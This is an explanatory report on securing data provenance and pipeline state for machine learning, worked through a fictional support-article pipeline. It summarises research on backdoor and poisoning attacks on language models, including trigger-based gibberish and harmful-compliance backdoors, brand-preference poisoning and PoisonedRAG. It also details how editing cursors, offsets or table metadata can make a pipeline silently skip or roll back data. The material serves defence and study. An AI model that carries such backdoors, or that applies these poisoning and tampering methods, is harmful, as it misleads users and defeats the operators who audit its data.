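# Validating Data Provenance and Protecting Pipeline State in Machine Learning

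## What are data provenance and pipeline state?

Data provenance is evidence of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Pipeline state is the information a data pipeline keeps from one run to the next, such as how far it has read in a source, which files make up a dataset and which documents it has already indexed. Both matter in machine learning because models depend on data that other people or earlier programs collected. Training data shapes a model's behaviour, and a retrieval index, which is a searchable store of documents, supplies a language model with passages when it answers a question.

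A model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic, according to joint guidance from six government agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2025). Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data so that a model or retrieval system behaves as the attacker wants. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) lists seven data components in the supply chain behind AI systems, including training data, testing data and model weights. Training data usually arrives through an ETL (extract, transform, load) pipeline, which is software that takes data from its sources, changes its form and writes it to a store. The term here also covers pipelines that load data before transforming it.

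### The path of one article

This report uses an invented company as its example throughout. The company sells household appliances and keeps 10,000 support articles in a help-desk system hosted by a supplier. Its staff write most of the articles, and the appliance manufacturers write the rest. About 40 articles change each day. Every night, a pipeline uses the articles' "updated_at" times to find and load the changed ones. The same load feeds both a fine-tuning set, which contains examples for further training an existing language model, and the retrieval index behind the company's customer chatbot.

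Article 4821 gives the warranty on a kettle as two years. On the evening of 5 October 2026, an editor corrects a spelling mistake in it, and the help-desk system sets the article's "updated_at" field to 21:14:09. That night the pipeline extracts the article by requesting its number, title, text and timestamp from the help-desk system. It then transforms the article, starting by stripping out the page markup. For the fine-tuning set, it pairs a question about the kettle's warranty with the article's answer. For the index, it cuts the text into three passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together so that a search can find them. Finally, the pipeline loads the pair into the training file and the three passages into the index, where they replace the passages from the article's previous version.

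After the editor corrected one spelling mistake and saved the article, the pipeline produced a training pair and three indexed passages from it. None of these matches the saved article byte for byte, so a fingerprint of the article can't directly verify them. Anyone who wants to know why the chatbot promises two years needs a record that links the passage to the article and the article to its editor.

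### Full loads, incremental loads and the state file

A full load reads everything every time. For the company that means 300,000 article reads in thirty nights to pick up some 1,200 changes. An incremental load asks only for what has changed since the previous run, around 40 articles. A full load can start from nothing, whereas "since the previous run" has a meaning only if some record outlives that run. The usual record is a cursor, a stored position such as a timestamp or an offset from which the next run resumes. The company's pipeline keeps its cursor in a state file, the general name for a file or database record that holds pipeline state:

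```json
{
  "pipeline": "support_articles",
  "cursor_field": "updated_at",
  "last_value": "2026-10-05T21:14:09Z",
  "hashes_at_last_value": ["a41f09c2"]
}
```

Article 4821 was the last to change that evening, so its timestamp became the cursor. The fourth field holds a shortened fingerprint of every article with exactly that timestamp.

The invented pipeline works much like dlt, a Python library for loading data. dltHub's *Cursor-based incremental loading* explains the procedure with a source that lists software issues. On the first run no cursor exists, so the library starts from an initial value, 1 January 1970 in the example, and in effect performs a full load. As the data arrives, the library tracks the newest "updated_at" value and stores it. The next run passes that value to the source as a lower bound. The bound is inclusive because, if a source records only the day of a change,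 more rows may well appear for a day that the pipeline has already read, and a strict "later than" would miss them. Some rows therefore come back a second time, and the library removes them by comparing a hash of each row's content, or the row's primary key where it has one.

The order of the last two steps matters too. If the company's pipeline saved its new cursor before it finished writing the articles, a crash in between would make it miss the unwritten ones unless someone edited them again. If it writes the articles first, a crash only causes repeats.

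All of this assumes that timestamps increase with every change. Databricks, a data-platform company, says the cursor in its connector to Workday reports must increase with each new or updated row. If the help desk restored an old article from a backup with its old timestamp, the article would be behind the cursor and the pipeline would never request it. The pipeline would also miss the deletion of an article, because no row remains to carry a new timestamp.

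Pipeline state can be kept in different places. The small open-source loader extral writes it to a plain file named state.json. dltHub's library, dlt, also loads it into a table at the destination and restores it from there when a run begins on a clean machine. When the Airflow scheduler sets the start and end of each run, dlt relies on that schedule instead of its own state. A manifest, which lists the files or records in one version of a dataset and usually their hashes, is also pipeline state. Anyone who can write to any of these places can influence what the next run reads or what the next training job accepts.

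### Provenance, lineage, integrity and authenticity

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions of *provenance*. The broad one covers the chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location and changes of a system and its associated data. The narrow one covers only metadata about the source of specified data. A single field reading "source: help desk" would satisfy the narrow definition. The broad one would also require the company to record that an editor changed article 4821 on 5 October, and where the copies went.

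Lineage is the part of provenance that links each output to the inputs and steps that produced it. Sources use the terms loosely. NNLM's *Data Provenance*, a page from a network of US medical libraries, gives "data lineage" as another name for provenance, while Shared Assessments' *Data Lineage and Data Provenance* (2020) associates lineage with the tracking of data and the history of its processing. The distinction is still useful. The lineage of an indexed passage leads back through the cutting and stripping steps to article 4821, and its provenance also includes who wrote the article. Authorship is often missing from the record because, according to RAND's *Data Provenance*, origin tracking typically begins at ingestion, when an organisation first collects the data. Such a record would start with the help desk's response, and the company would have to take the supplier's word for everything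 earlier.

In security, integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored, according to NIST's *data integrity* entry. One version of the definition also rules out accidental change and loss. Integrity is therefore always judged from a particular moment. Authenticity, according to NIST's *authenticity* entry, means that the data came from its purported source.

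Neither property establishes that data is true. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) separates three ideas that are often confused under the word "integrity". Data integrity concerns whether data values stay constant, correctness integrity concerns whether the information they represent is accurate, and source integrity concerns whether the sources and handling are trustworthy. If the editor of article 4821 mistypes the two-year warranty as three years and saves it, the article reaches the index unaltered, from the source it names and with complete lineage, but it is false. If a colleague pastes the correct figure into the training file without recording where it came from, the figure is true but its origin is unknown. A forger might also send an article in a manufacturer's name. If the pipeline recorded a fingerprint on arrival, every later comparison would confirm only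 that the forgery had not changed since then.

Authenticity depends on integrity, though. Shirey points out that nobody can verify where data came from if it has changed in transit.

Official texts sometimes use "integrity" in a broader sense. The six agencies use the US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which is the degree to which data can be trusted because of its provenance, lineage and conformance with business rules. NIST also reproduces a definition from US law that includes authenticity and non-repudiation (the assurance that a sender cannot later deny having sent something). An instruction to "verify integrity" may therefore require a simple comparison of fingerprints or much broader checks. Here integrity means only that data has not changed without authorisation since a stated moment.

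### Hashes, MACs, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash is a short value, computed from data, that for practical purposes changes whenever the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, which programs usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. If the warranty field of article 4821 holds the single character 2, and someone changes it to 3, the hashes begin as follows:

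```text
SHA-256("2") = d4735e3a265e16ee...
SHA-256("3") = 4e07408562bedb8b...
```

SHA-256 always gives the same hash for the same input, and no known method finds two different inputs with the same hash. Simpler checks are weaker. In Shirey's example, a single parity bit detects changes to an odd number of bits but misses changes to an even number. A cyclic redundancy check is suited to detecting accidental damage, but it is not a cryptographic hash, and an attacker can alter the data without changing the check's value.

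Because hashing needs no secret, someone who can alter the article and overwrite the stored hash can compute a new hash that passes the comparison. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by using a secret key. The pipeline computes the code from the data and the key, stores it with the data, and repeats the computation when it next reads the data. An intruder without the key cannot produce a matching code for altered data. But everyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so a MAC cannot be used to tell which of two key-holders wrote a file.

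A digital signature separates the ability to sign data from the ability to check the signature. As Shirey describes it, the signer hashes the data and then transforms the hash with a private key that only the signer controls. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the data, but nobody can forge a signature without the private key. The person checking still has to know whose public key it is. A signature can also cover a statement about data. An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made, for example from which inputs and by which process.

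According to NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry, MACs and signatures provide assurance that data has not changed since they were created. They do not detect earlier changes. If an attacker alters an article at nine o'clock and the company signs it at ten, the signature will still verify. Last month's article will also verify under last month's signature, which allows rollback, the replacement of current data or state with an older version that was once valid.

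For 10,000 articles the company could hash each one separately, but it would then have 10,000 hashes to protect. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. Take four articles, A to D, and write H for the hash function:

```text
hA = H(A)    hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)    hD = H(D)
hAB  = H(hA, hB)
hCD  = H(hC, hD)
root = H(hAB, hCD)
```

A change to any article changes its hash, then the hash above it, then the root. To check article C alone, a program needs C, the values hD and hAB, and a copy of the root from a trusted source. It hashes C, combines the result with hD, combines that with hAB, and compares the outcome with the root. Together, hD and hAB form an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the collection adds one value to the proof, so a collection of 10,000 articles needs at most 14 values, or 448 bytes with SHA-256, and the program doesn't have to read the other 9,999 articles. The proof establishes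 that C belongs to the collection, but not what else the collection contains.

Many transparency logs are built on Merkle trees. These logs are append-only records in which later removal or alteration of an entry can be detected. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such logs for the certificates that identify websites, so that anyone can audit both the issuers and the logs. The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (July 2026) goes further by making the inclusion proof part of the certificate.

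### Who can alter data or state

An outside source can introduce false data without breaking into the pipeline. For example, an appliance maker that writes its own articles can put a false warranty in one of them, and the pipeline will collect it that night as an ordinary change. The six agencies note that third-party data may be inaccurate through malice or by mistake, and the two look the same to the company.

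A supplier can alter more. The firm that hosts the help desk can change any of the 10,000 articles before the pipeline reads them, as well as the timestamps the pipeline uses to set its cursor. An insider, such as an engineer who maintains the pipeline, may have write access further downstream, to the training file, the index and the state file. An insider can also get at the provenance records, which is why the US federal control set out in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04* also covers unauthorised changes to those records.

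A service account is a login for a program rather than a person. The company's nightly pipeline has one that can read the help desk and write to both destinations and the state file. Anyone who steals its credentials can do the same, and their changes will appear in the logs under the pipeline's account name. If the account also has access to the signing key, those changes will carry valid signatures.

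The last item on the list is a fault with no attacker behind it. Shirey's definition of corruption covers human error, hardware and software error, and natural disaster as well as deliberate tampering. Some of these faults result from how incremental loading works. Incorta's *Incremental Load*, the documentation of a data-analytics product, warns that under the product's default strategy for query-based tables, the next job may skip records that changed while an extraction was running. dltHub gives a similar warning that if a user declares that a source returns its rows in order and it does not, the library can stop reading early and miss some of them. An upstream change of units, such as the switch from miles to kilometres that the six agencies mention, corrupts data even when no rows are missing. If the help-desk supplier started recording warranties in months, article 4821 would arrive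 with 24 instead of 2, and a pipeline that still appended "years" would load a 24-year warranty into both the fine-tuning set and the index.

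## How much altered data does it take to change a model's output?

In the company's retrieval index, one article with the wrong unit is enough to produce a wrong answer about the kettle, because the chatbot reads the passage directly. Training data affects output less directly. A model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so one might expect a few bad documents to have little effect. Earlier experiments on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, usually let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is more text than an attacker could practically supply.

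### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of these on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

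The researchers wanted to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

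The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. It worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the models' curves largely overlapped.

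Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, though they did not test this explanation separately.

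The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the appliance company does. The team used the public interface of GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, to fine-tune it to switch to German on a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones for the attack to pass an 80% success rate. If the company's fine-tuning set holds one pair for each of its 10,000 articles, 90 pairs are 0.9% of it, or a little over two days of ordinary edits. Ninety is not a safe limit, because changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, moved the number needed to pass 80% between 20 and 90.

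Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. Complying with harmful requests is much more serious than producing gibberish, but the experiment assumed an attacker who could write directly into the fine-tuning data. They note that the feasibility of such access is less well studied than the feasibility of altering the public web.

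### Why dataset-wide statistics miss it

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. For the largest model, the proportion works out as follows:

```text
250 documents x 1,680 tokens        =         420,000 poisoned tokens
13 billion parameters x 20 tokens   = 260,000,000,000 training tokens
420,000 / 260,000,000,000           = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%
```

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents make up 0.0035% of the data. The percentage falls as the dataset grows, although the attacker does the same work.

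Suppose a pipeline measures the share of tokens that look like gibberish, and the clean data scores 1%. Even if every poisoned token counted as gibberish, the score would rise only to 1.00016%. Ordinary variation between web crawls could easily hide that increase. Averages such as document length or vocabulary have the same weakness, since 420,000 tokens barely affect an average over 260 billion. Reading a random sample is also unlikely to reveal the poisoning. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains about 260 million of them, and a sample of 10,000 has roughly a 1% chance of including even one of the 250 poisoned documents. Comparison with a trusted earlier hash can detect a change to even a single record, because it checks each record exactly.

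Tests of the finished model can also miss the change, because ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five batches of poisoned data and then on clean data again. Its accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

A model's overall quality does depend on the share of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained poisoned and clean models with the same design, amount of data and training schedule, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and the exponent a is not a whole number. This surprised them because a smooth model of training predicts an exponent of 2. A well-trained model is at a minimum of its loss (its measured error),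 where a small change to the parameters raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change.

Their explanation starts from rare examples that carry much of the useful signal. If training caps the influence of any one example at a level τ, it loses some of that signal. Raising the cap recovers the signal but lets more poison through. For positive constants β and γ, which depend on the data and the poison, the balance is:

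```text
error from capping rare clean examples:    τ^(-β)
error from poison under the same cap:      ε x τ^γ
the two balance when τ = ε^(-1/(β+γ)), and each is then ε^(β/(β+γ))
loss grows as the square of the error:     ε^(2β/(β+γ))
```

With β = 1 and γ = 2, the exponent is 2/3, so cutting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage only about 22-fold, compared with 10,000-fold under the square law. Small shares of poisoned data can therefore reduce quality more than the smooth theory suggests. But Halder and colleagues used larger shares than the backdoor experiments and did not measure backdoors, so their law cannot predict the effect of 250 documents with a trigger. Applying this mechanism to real language models also depends on an assumption about how training behaves, which they present as a hypothesis.

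### False claims instead of gibberish

An attacker may want a model to produce plausible falsehoods rather than fail obviously. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre.

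That share, 0.001%, is about six times the 0.00016% in the largest gibberish experiment, but this does not show that medical falsehoods are harder to implant, because the behaviours and measures differ. The amount of text an attacker would have to alter also depends on the dataset's size. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to favour one brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault. Their five model sizes ran from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. For each of three pairs of brands, they wrote 60 short questions with answers praising the attacker's choice. They used 40 for poisoning and kept 20 for the test, in which they recorded how often the model gave a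 higher probability to the answer favouring that brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data and tested it again. The largest model chose the attacker's brand at these rates:

| Poisoned share of pretraining tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
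| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest dose of altered data shifted the model's preference by 11 points, and raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing. This shift changes how likely the model is to give a particular output, which is a much weaker effect than a backdoor that works almost every time it is triggered.

Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which can be converted to a token count. They trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the data is about 260,000 tokens for the 65-million-parameter model, and 0.001% is about 284,000 tokens for the 709-million-parameter model. The shifts were also similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points. With 0.001% poison, the smaller model shifted by only 3 points. This fits the idea that the count matters more than the percentage, but the models also differ in size, and the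 experiment did not separate the effect of size from that of the count.

The attacker in this scenario only needs to be able to post text on web pages that a crawler might collect, without access to the training code, the dataset or the model. Most such text never reaches a dataset, and the researchers estimate that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to place 250 documents in a final training set. Anthropic similarly says of its own result that attackers were already limited mainly by getting their material into a dataset, and less by how many examples they could write.

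### Whether the change survives later training

The strongest reason for caution about these numbers, also shown in the table, is that clean fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference, and developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. At the 0.1% dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues also tried poison without chat labels, which is harder to filter out. It shifted the largest model by 18 points before fine-tuning, but the model showed no measurable preference for the attacker's brand afterwards.

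Souly and colleagues found a similar weakness in their language-switching backdoor. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. At least 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. They did not apply realistic safety training to their 72 models with gibberish backdoors, so the 250-document result shows that a model can learn the behaviour but leaves open whether a released product would keep it.

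Earlier results are mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors lasted through later training while backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that larger models retained backdoors better, the opposite of the trend in the brand experiment, but they inserted their backdoors during fine-tuning, not pretraining. These experiments differ in the behaviours they tested, when the backdoors were inserted and what training followed, so they do not settle whether backdoors are easier or harder to remove from larger models. For gibberish backdoors, Anthropic describes the pattern beyond 13 billion parameters as unclear.

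### A handful of passages in a retrieval index

To work, a poisoned text in a retrieval index must rank high enough in the search for a particular question and then lead the language model to the attacker's answer. Its effect does not have to persist through later training. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technique behind the company's chatbot. For each target question, drawn from the NQ benchmark, the researchers added five malicious texts to a database of 2,681,468 clean texts. The system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions, while five competing attack methods each stayed below 70%. In this black-box test, the attacker could not inspect the retrieval model's internals but had to choose the questions in advance.

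Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database, close to the proportion in the largest pretraining experiment. The percentage matters even less here because the language model reads only the few passages that the search returns. If the search returns five passages and all of them are malicious, the model receives no legitimate evidence from the database.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) questioned how practical *PoisonedRAG* was, objecting mainly that the attack works only when malicious texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved passages. The paper proposed an alternative, CorruptRAG, and compared it with four existing attacks on three benchmark datasets.

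Under this objection, the number of false passages an outsider needs in the kettle example depends on how many of the retrieved passages are correct. If the chatbot retrieves five passages and one gives the correct warranty, the outsider needs two false ones to outnumber it. If three are correct, the outsider cannot outnumber them without pushing one out of the results. Someone who can write to the index may need to alter only one record, because replacing the correct passage also removes the competing answer. This follows from how the index works, but neither group's experiment measured it.

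*PoisonedRAG* also tested several defences and found them insufficient. These included paraphrasing, which rewords the question so that text written to match the original wording may no longer fit, and perplexity-based detection, which looks for text that reads unnaturally. The 97% figure applies to the search and language models in that 2024 experiment and is not a failure rate for chatbots in use today. Once the company finds a false passage, it can delete it, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. Graf and colleagues warn that a poisoned pretraining set may require retraining the model from scratch.

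### Experiments and confirmed incidents

Experiments like these measure what a given amount of poisoned data can do under known conditions, not how often attackers use it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting the data through realistic later training of the model. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into stored copies of web pages to avoid harming real sites, and the medical attack was also simulated.

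To confirm that data poisoning caused a strange answer, an investigator would need the altered records, evidence that someone altered them deliberately, and a comparison showing that the output changes when those records are removed. A vendor survey that asks firms whether they have suffered data poisoning collects none of this evidence. If the supplier's change of units led the chatbot to promise a 24-year warranty, the company could answer "yes" in good faith even though no one had attacked it.

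## What can an attacker do by changing a state file?

A poisoning attack alters the text that a model learns from or reads. An attacker who can write to pipeline state can control which articles reach the training file and the index without changing any of them, because each run starts from a few stored values. In the company's case, the most important of these is a single timestamp.

### Cursors and bookmarks

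Singer, an open standard for moving data between systems, uses a tap to extract records and a target to load them. A tap can accept a file named state.json that holds its position from the previous run. Meltano's *Singer Spec* requires this file to be JSON but leaves its structure to each tap. It recommends one bookmark for each stream of records, such as the newest "updated_at" value. During a run, the tap emits state messages among the records, and the target passes each one on after loading the records that came before it. The command in Meltano's *Stream State* saves the last of these messages as the state.json for the next run. The specification includes no hash or signature for the file, so the tap cannot distinguish a bookmark written by the last run from one someone typed in. Fivetran's *State Management* describes a similar design, in which a connector receives its last saved JSON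 dictionary at the start of every sync.

Meltano, which runs Singer pipelines, stores state in its own database by default but can use a local folder or a cloud storage bucket instead. One command overwrites the stored state after a confirmation prompt, which an option can skip. According to Meltano's *State Backends*, some storage options use a lock, a small file with a timestamp that makes other runs wait. The lock keeps two runs from overwriting each other's state, but a person with write access to the folder can ignore it. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, stores state in a local JSON file by default, and locking is optional, according to HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking*.

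People edit cursors for ordinary reasons, so a changed cursor is not in itself evidence of an attack. Airbyte, a data-loading platform, lets users edit a connection's cursor on its settings page. Airbyte's *Modifying connection state* explains that this allows a sync to start from any past date, and warns that an edit may break the connection and force a full reload. In the forum post *How to sync 300Gb, or set cursor value?*, a user facing a transfer of about 100 hours wanted to move the cursor forward to load only fresh data. The user had found a database command that rewrites the cursor in Airbyte's state table, but the table had no entry for that connection.

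AWS Glue, Amazon's ETL service, calls its cursors job bookmarks and keeps them in its own database rather than in a file that an attacker could edit. But anyone with permission to manage a job's bookmark can reset it or rewind it to an earlier run. AWS's *Tracking processed data using job bookmarks* also says that if an engineer points a job at a new folder and leaves the old bookmark in place, Glue may skip files in the new folder because it treats them as already processed. An attacker who could edit the job could cause the same data loss deliberately.

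### Stream offsets and checkpoints

Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, divides each stream, or topic, into partitions and numbers the messages in each partition. A program that reads them commits its offset, the number it has reached, to a Kafka server. As Apache Kafka's *Distribution* explains, the server appends the offset to an internal topic and returns the last committed value when the program restarts. Kafka periodically compacts this topic because it needs only the most recent offset for each partition. After compaction, an investigator can no longer use the topic to find an offset's value before someone changed it.

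Apache Kafka's *Message Format* specifies a cyclic redundancy check for each batch of messages that Kafka stores. The check can detect damage to a stored batch, but not a false offset that arrives through an ordinary commit, because Kafka stores that offset with a correct check value too.

Permissions are a stronger barrier. An example in AxonOps' *ACL Configuration* gives a program "Read" and "Describe" rights over a topic and a consumer group (a set of programs that share the reading) so that it can commit offsets. Those rights do not limit which offset it commits. According to Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs*, only super users can access a topic or group that no rule covers, unless a configuration setting gives everyone access. Administrators can use Kafka's standard tool to move a group to the earliest or latest message, a chosen offset or a chosen date, as Conduktor's *KIP-122*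 describes. The group must be inactive at the time, according to Aiven's *View and reset consumer group offsets*, but a pipeline that runs only at night is inactive for most of the day.

Spark and Flink, two stream-processing systems, write their own checkpoints to file or object storage. A checkpoint records the job's position in each source and intermediate results such as running counts. When reading from Kafka, both systems restart from the checkpoint rather than the offset committed to Kafka, so an attacker would have to alter the checkpoint to make the job skip messages.

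### Table metadata and dataset pointers

Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake are formats for large tables stored as many data files. A storage folder may contain thousands of files from different dates, and the table's metadata determines which are current. Delta Lake keeps a numbered log of files added to and removed from the table. In Iceberg, a catalogue entry points to a metadata file, which records a snapshot whose manifests list the data files. Both formats require a path and size for each listed file, but neither requires a hash of its contents. If an attacker replaces a data file with another of the same name and size, the new file still matches the listing.

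DVC, a tool for versioning datasets, puts a small text file containing a hash of the dataset in a project's Git repository and stores the data itself elsewhere. Anyone with a trusted copy of that file can use the hash to check the data. But an attacker who can commit to the repository can replace the hash with that of another dataset, and the check will then pass for the wrong data. The repository's history would show the change to anyone who reviewed it.

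### Orchestrator databases

An orchestrator starts a pipeline's tasks in order and records their outcomes. Apache Airflow, a widely used orchestrator, keeps its run histories and connection settings in a metadata database. According to Airflow's example code, users commonly kept cursors in Airflow Variables, which are general-purpose settings, until version 3.3 introduced a store that ties a cursor to a dataset. That store also uses the metadata database by default.

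According to Apache Airflow's *Asset State Store*, any task that names a dataset as an input or output can read, overwrite or delete that dataset's cursor. At the company, a reporting task that only reads the support articles could move the loading task's cursor. A company can also store the values elsewhere, such as in a cloud bucket, and keep only their addresses in the database. The sample code in Apache Airflow's *Task and Asset State Store Configuration* fetches the object at the address and reads it as JSON without checking a hash. Someone with write access to the bucket could then change a cursor without touching the database.

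| State | Location | Who can usually change it | Built-in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer state file | Meltano's database, a folder or a bucket | Anyone with write access there | None in the specification |
| Airbyte cursor | Airbyte's database | Users who can edit the connection; database administrators | Confirmation prompt |
| AWS Glue bookmark | Glue's service database | Anyone who can reset or rewind it | Version number that rises with each update |
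| Kafka offset | Internal Kafka topic | Programs that can commit for the group; administrators | Cyclic redundancy check |
| Spark or Flink checkpoint | File or object storage | The job's account; storage administrators | Depends on the version and storage |
| Iceberg or Delta Lake metadata | Files beside the data; for Iceberg, also a catalogue | Anyone who can commit to the table or write to its storage | File sizes, but no required content hash |
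| DVC pointer | Git repository | Anyone who can commit to the repository | Hash of the data; Git history for the pointer |
| Airflow cursor | Metadata database | Tasks that name the dataset; holders of database credentials | Value must be valid JSON |

### A cursor moved three days ahead

Suppose the company's pipeline runs at 22:00 every night. After the run on 5 October, its cursor is 21:14:09 that evening, the time of the last edit. An intruder then changes one character of the state file:

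```text
before:  "last_value": "2026-10-05T21:14:09Z"
after:   "last_value": "2026-10-08T21:14:09Z"
```

The next four runs all ask the help desk for articles changed since 21:14:09 on 8 October:

| Run | Changes that day | Articles loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 40 | 0 |
| 7 October | 40 | 0 |
| 8 October | 40 | 0 |
| 9 October | 40 | 40 |

The run on 9 October works normally and moves the cursor to that day's newest edit. No later run fetches the 120 changes from 6 to 8 October, so the index and the training file keep the old versions of those articles. If one of the edits removed a dangerous instruction for descaling a kettle, the chatbot would keep giving it.

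This figure depends on several conditions. The help desk must filter strictly by the cursor, following the rule in Airbyte's *Incremental Syncs* that a sync exports only records newer than the stored value. (The company's pipeline also requests records with exactly that value, which makes no difference here.) The pipeline must accept a future date and leave the cursor unchanged when no articles come back. Staff must make no edits between 21:14:09 and 22:00 on 8 October, since that night's run would load them, and nobody can have scheduled a full load in the meantime. Airbyte's connectors also offer a lookback window, which makes a sync read from a set number of days before its starting point. A three-day window would cancel this edit to the state file, but moving the cursor further ahead would still get past it.

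If an editor changes one of the affected articles again after 8 October, the pipeline loads the newest version, so some of the articles will be brought up to date without a repair. With 40 edits a day spread evenly over 10,000 articles, each article has a 0.4% chance of being edited on any day. If the 120 changes were to different articles, about 106 of those articles would still be out of date after another 30 days.

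Three empty nights in a row would be obvious to anyone who checked how many articles were loaded, but a smaller change to the cursor would be much harder to notice. Suppose an editor corrects a warranty at 10:05 on 6 October, and this is the fourth of the day's 40 edits. If the intruder sets the cursor to 10:06 that day, the night's run misses the first four edits and loads the other 36. Daily totals that average 40 would often vary by six or more by chance, so 36 would look normal.

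An outsider may be able to move the cursor without any access to the state file. Airflow's sample code for incremental loading sets the new cursor to the latest creation time among the rows just loaded. If the company's pipeline follows the same rule and the help-desk supplier dates one article 8 October when it is still 5 October, the pipeline itself will write the future date into its state. Because the lower bound is inclusive, the pipeline would fetch that article again every night, and the hash comparison would discard it as a repeat. Meltano's development kit guards against this with a "signpost", an upper limit that stops a bookmark from moving past the point up to which all records have arrived. Signposts are on by default for date and time cursors, except in streams the developer has declared sorted. They limit only the bookmark that a sync writes, so if someone edits the bookmark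 between runs, the next sync still starts from the edited value.

### Old records, old versions and other files

Moving the cursor backward makes the pipeline load records again. If the intruder sets it back by 30 days, the next run requests every article edited in that time, up to 1,200 of them. The help desk returns the current version of each article, so the index ends up with the same passages as before. But if the pipeline appends new question-and-answer pairs to the training file without removing old ones, the repeated articles gain weight in fine-tuning, including any false article an outsider had already planted. AWS warns that Glue doesn't clean up the output when someone rewinds a bookmark, because it tracks only source files, so a rewound job can write the same records twice.

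Replaying a Kafka stream is different because the stream holds the old messages. If each message contained one version of an article, the pipeline would reload the old versions in order before reaching the current one. If the run stopped partway, the old versions would remain in the index until it resumed.

An attacker with access to table metadata can roll back a whole dataset in one step. Suppose the company keeps its fine-tuning set in an Iceberg table, and someone changes the catalogue on the night of 5 October to point to the version from the night of 1 October. The next training job then reads the dataset without the 160 or so changes made in between. The company wrote every file in that version, so the files would still match any hashes recorded at the time. The attack works only while the older files exist, and both Iceberg and Delta Lake let operators delete files the table no longer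 needs.

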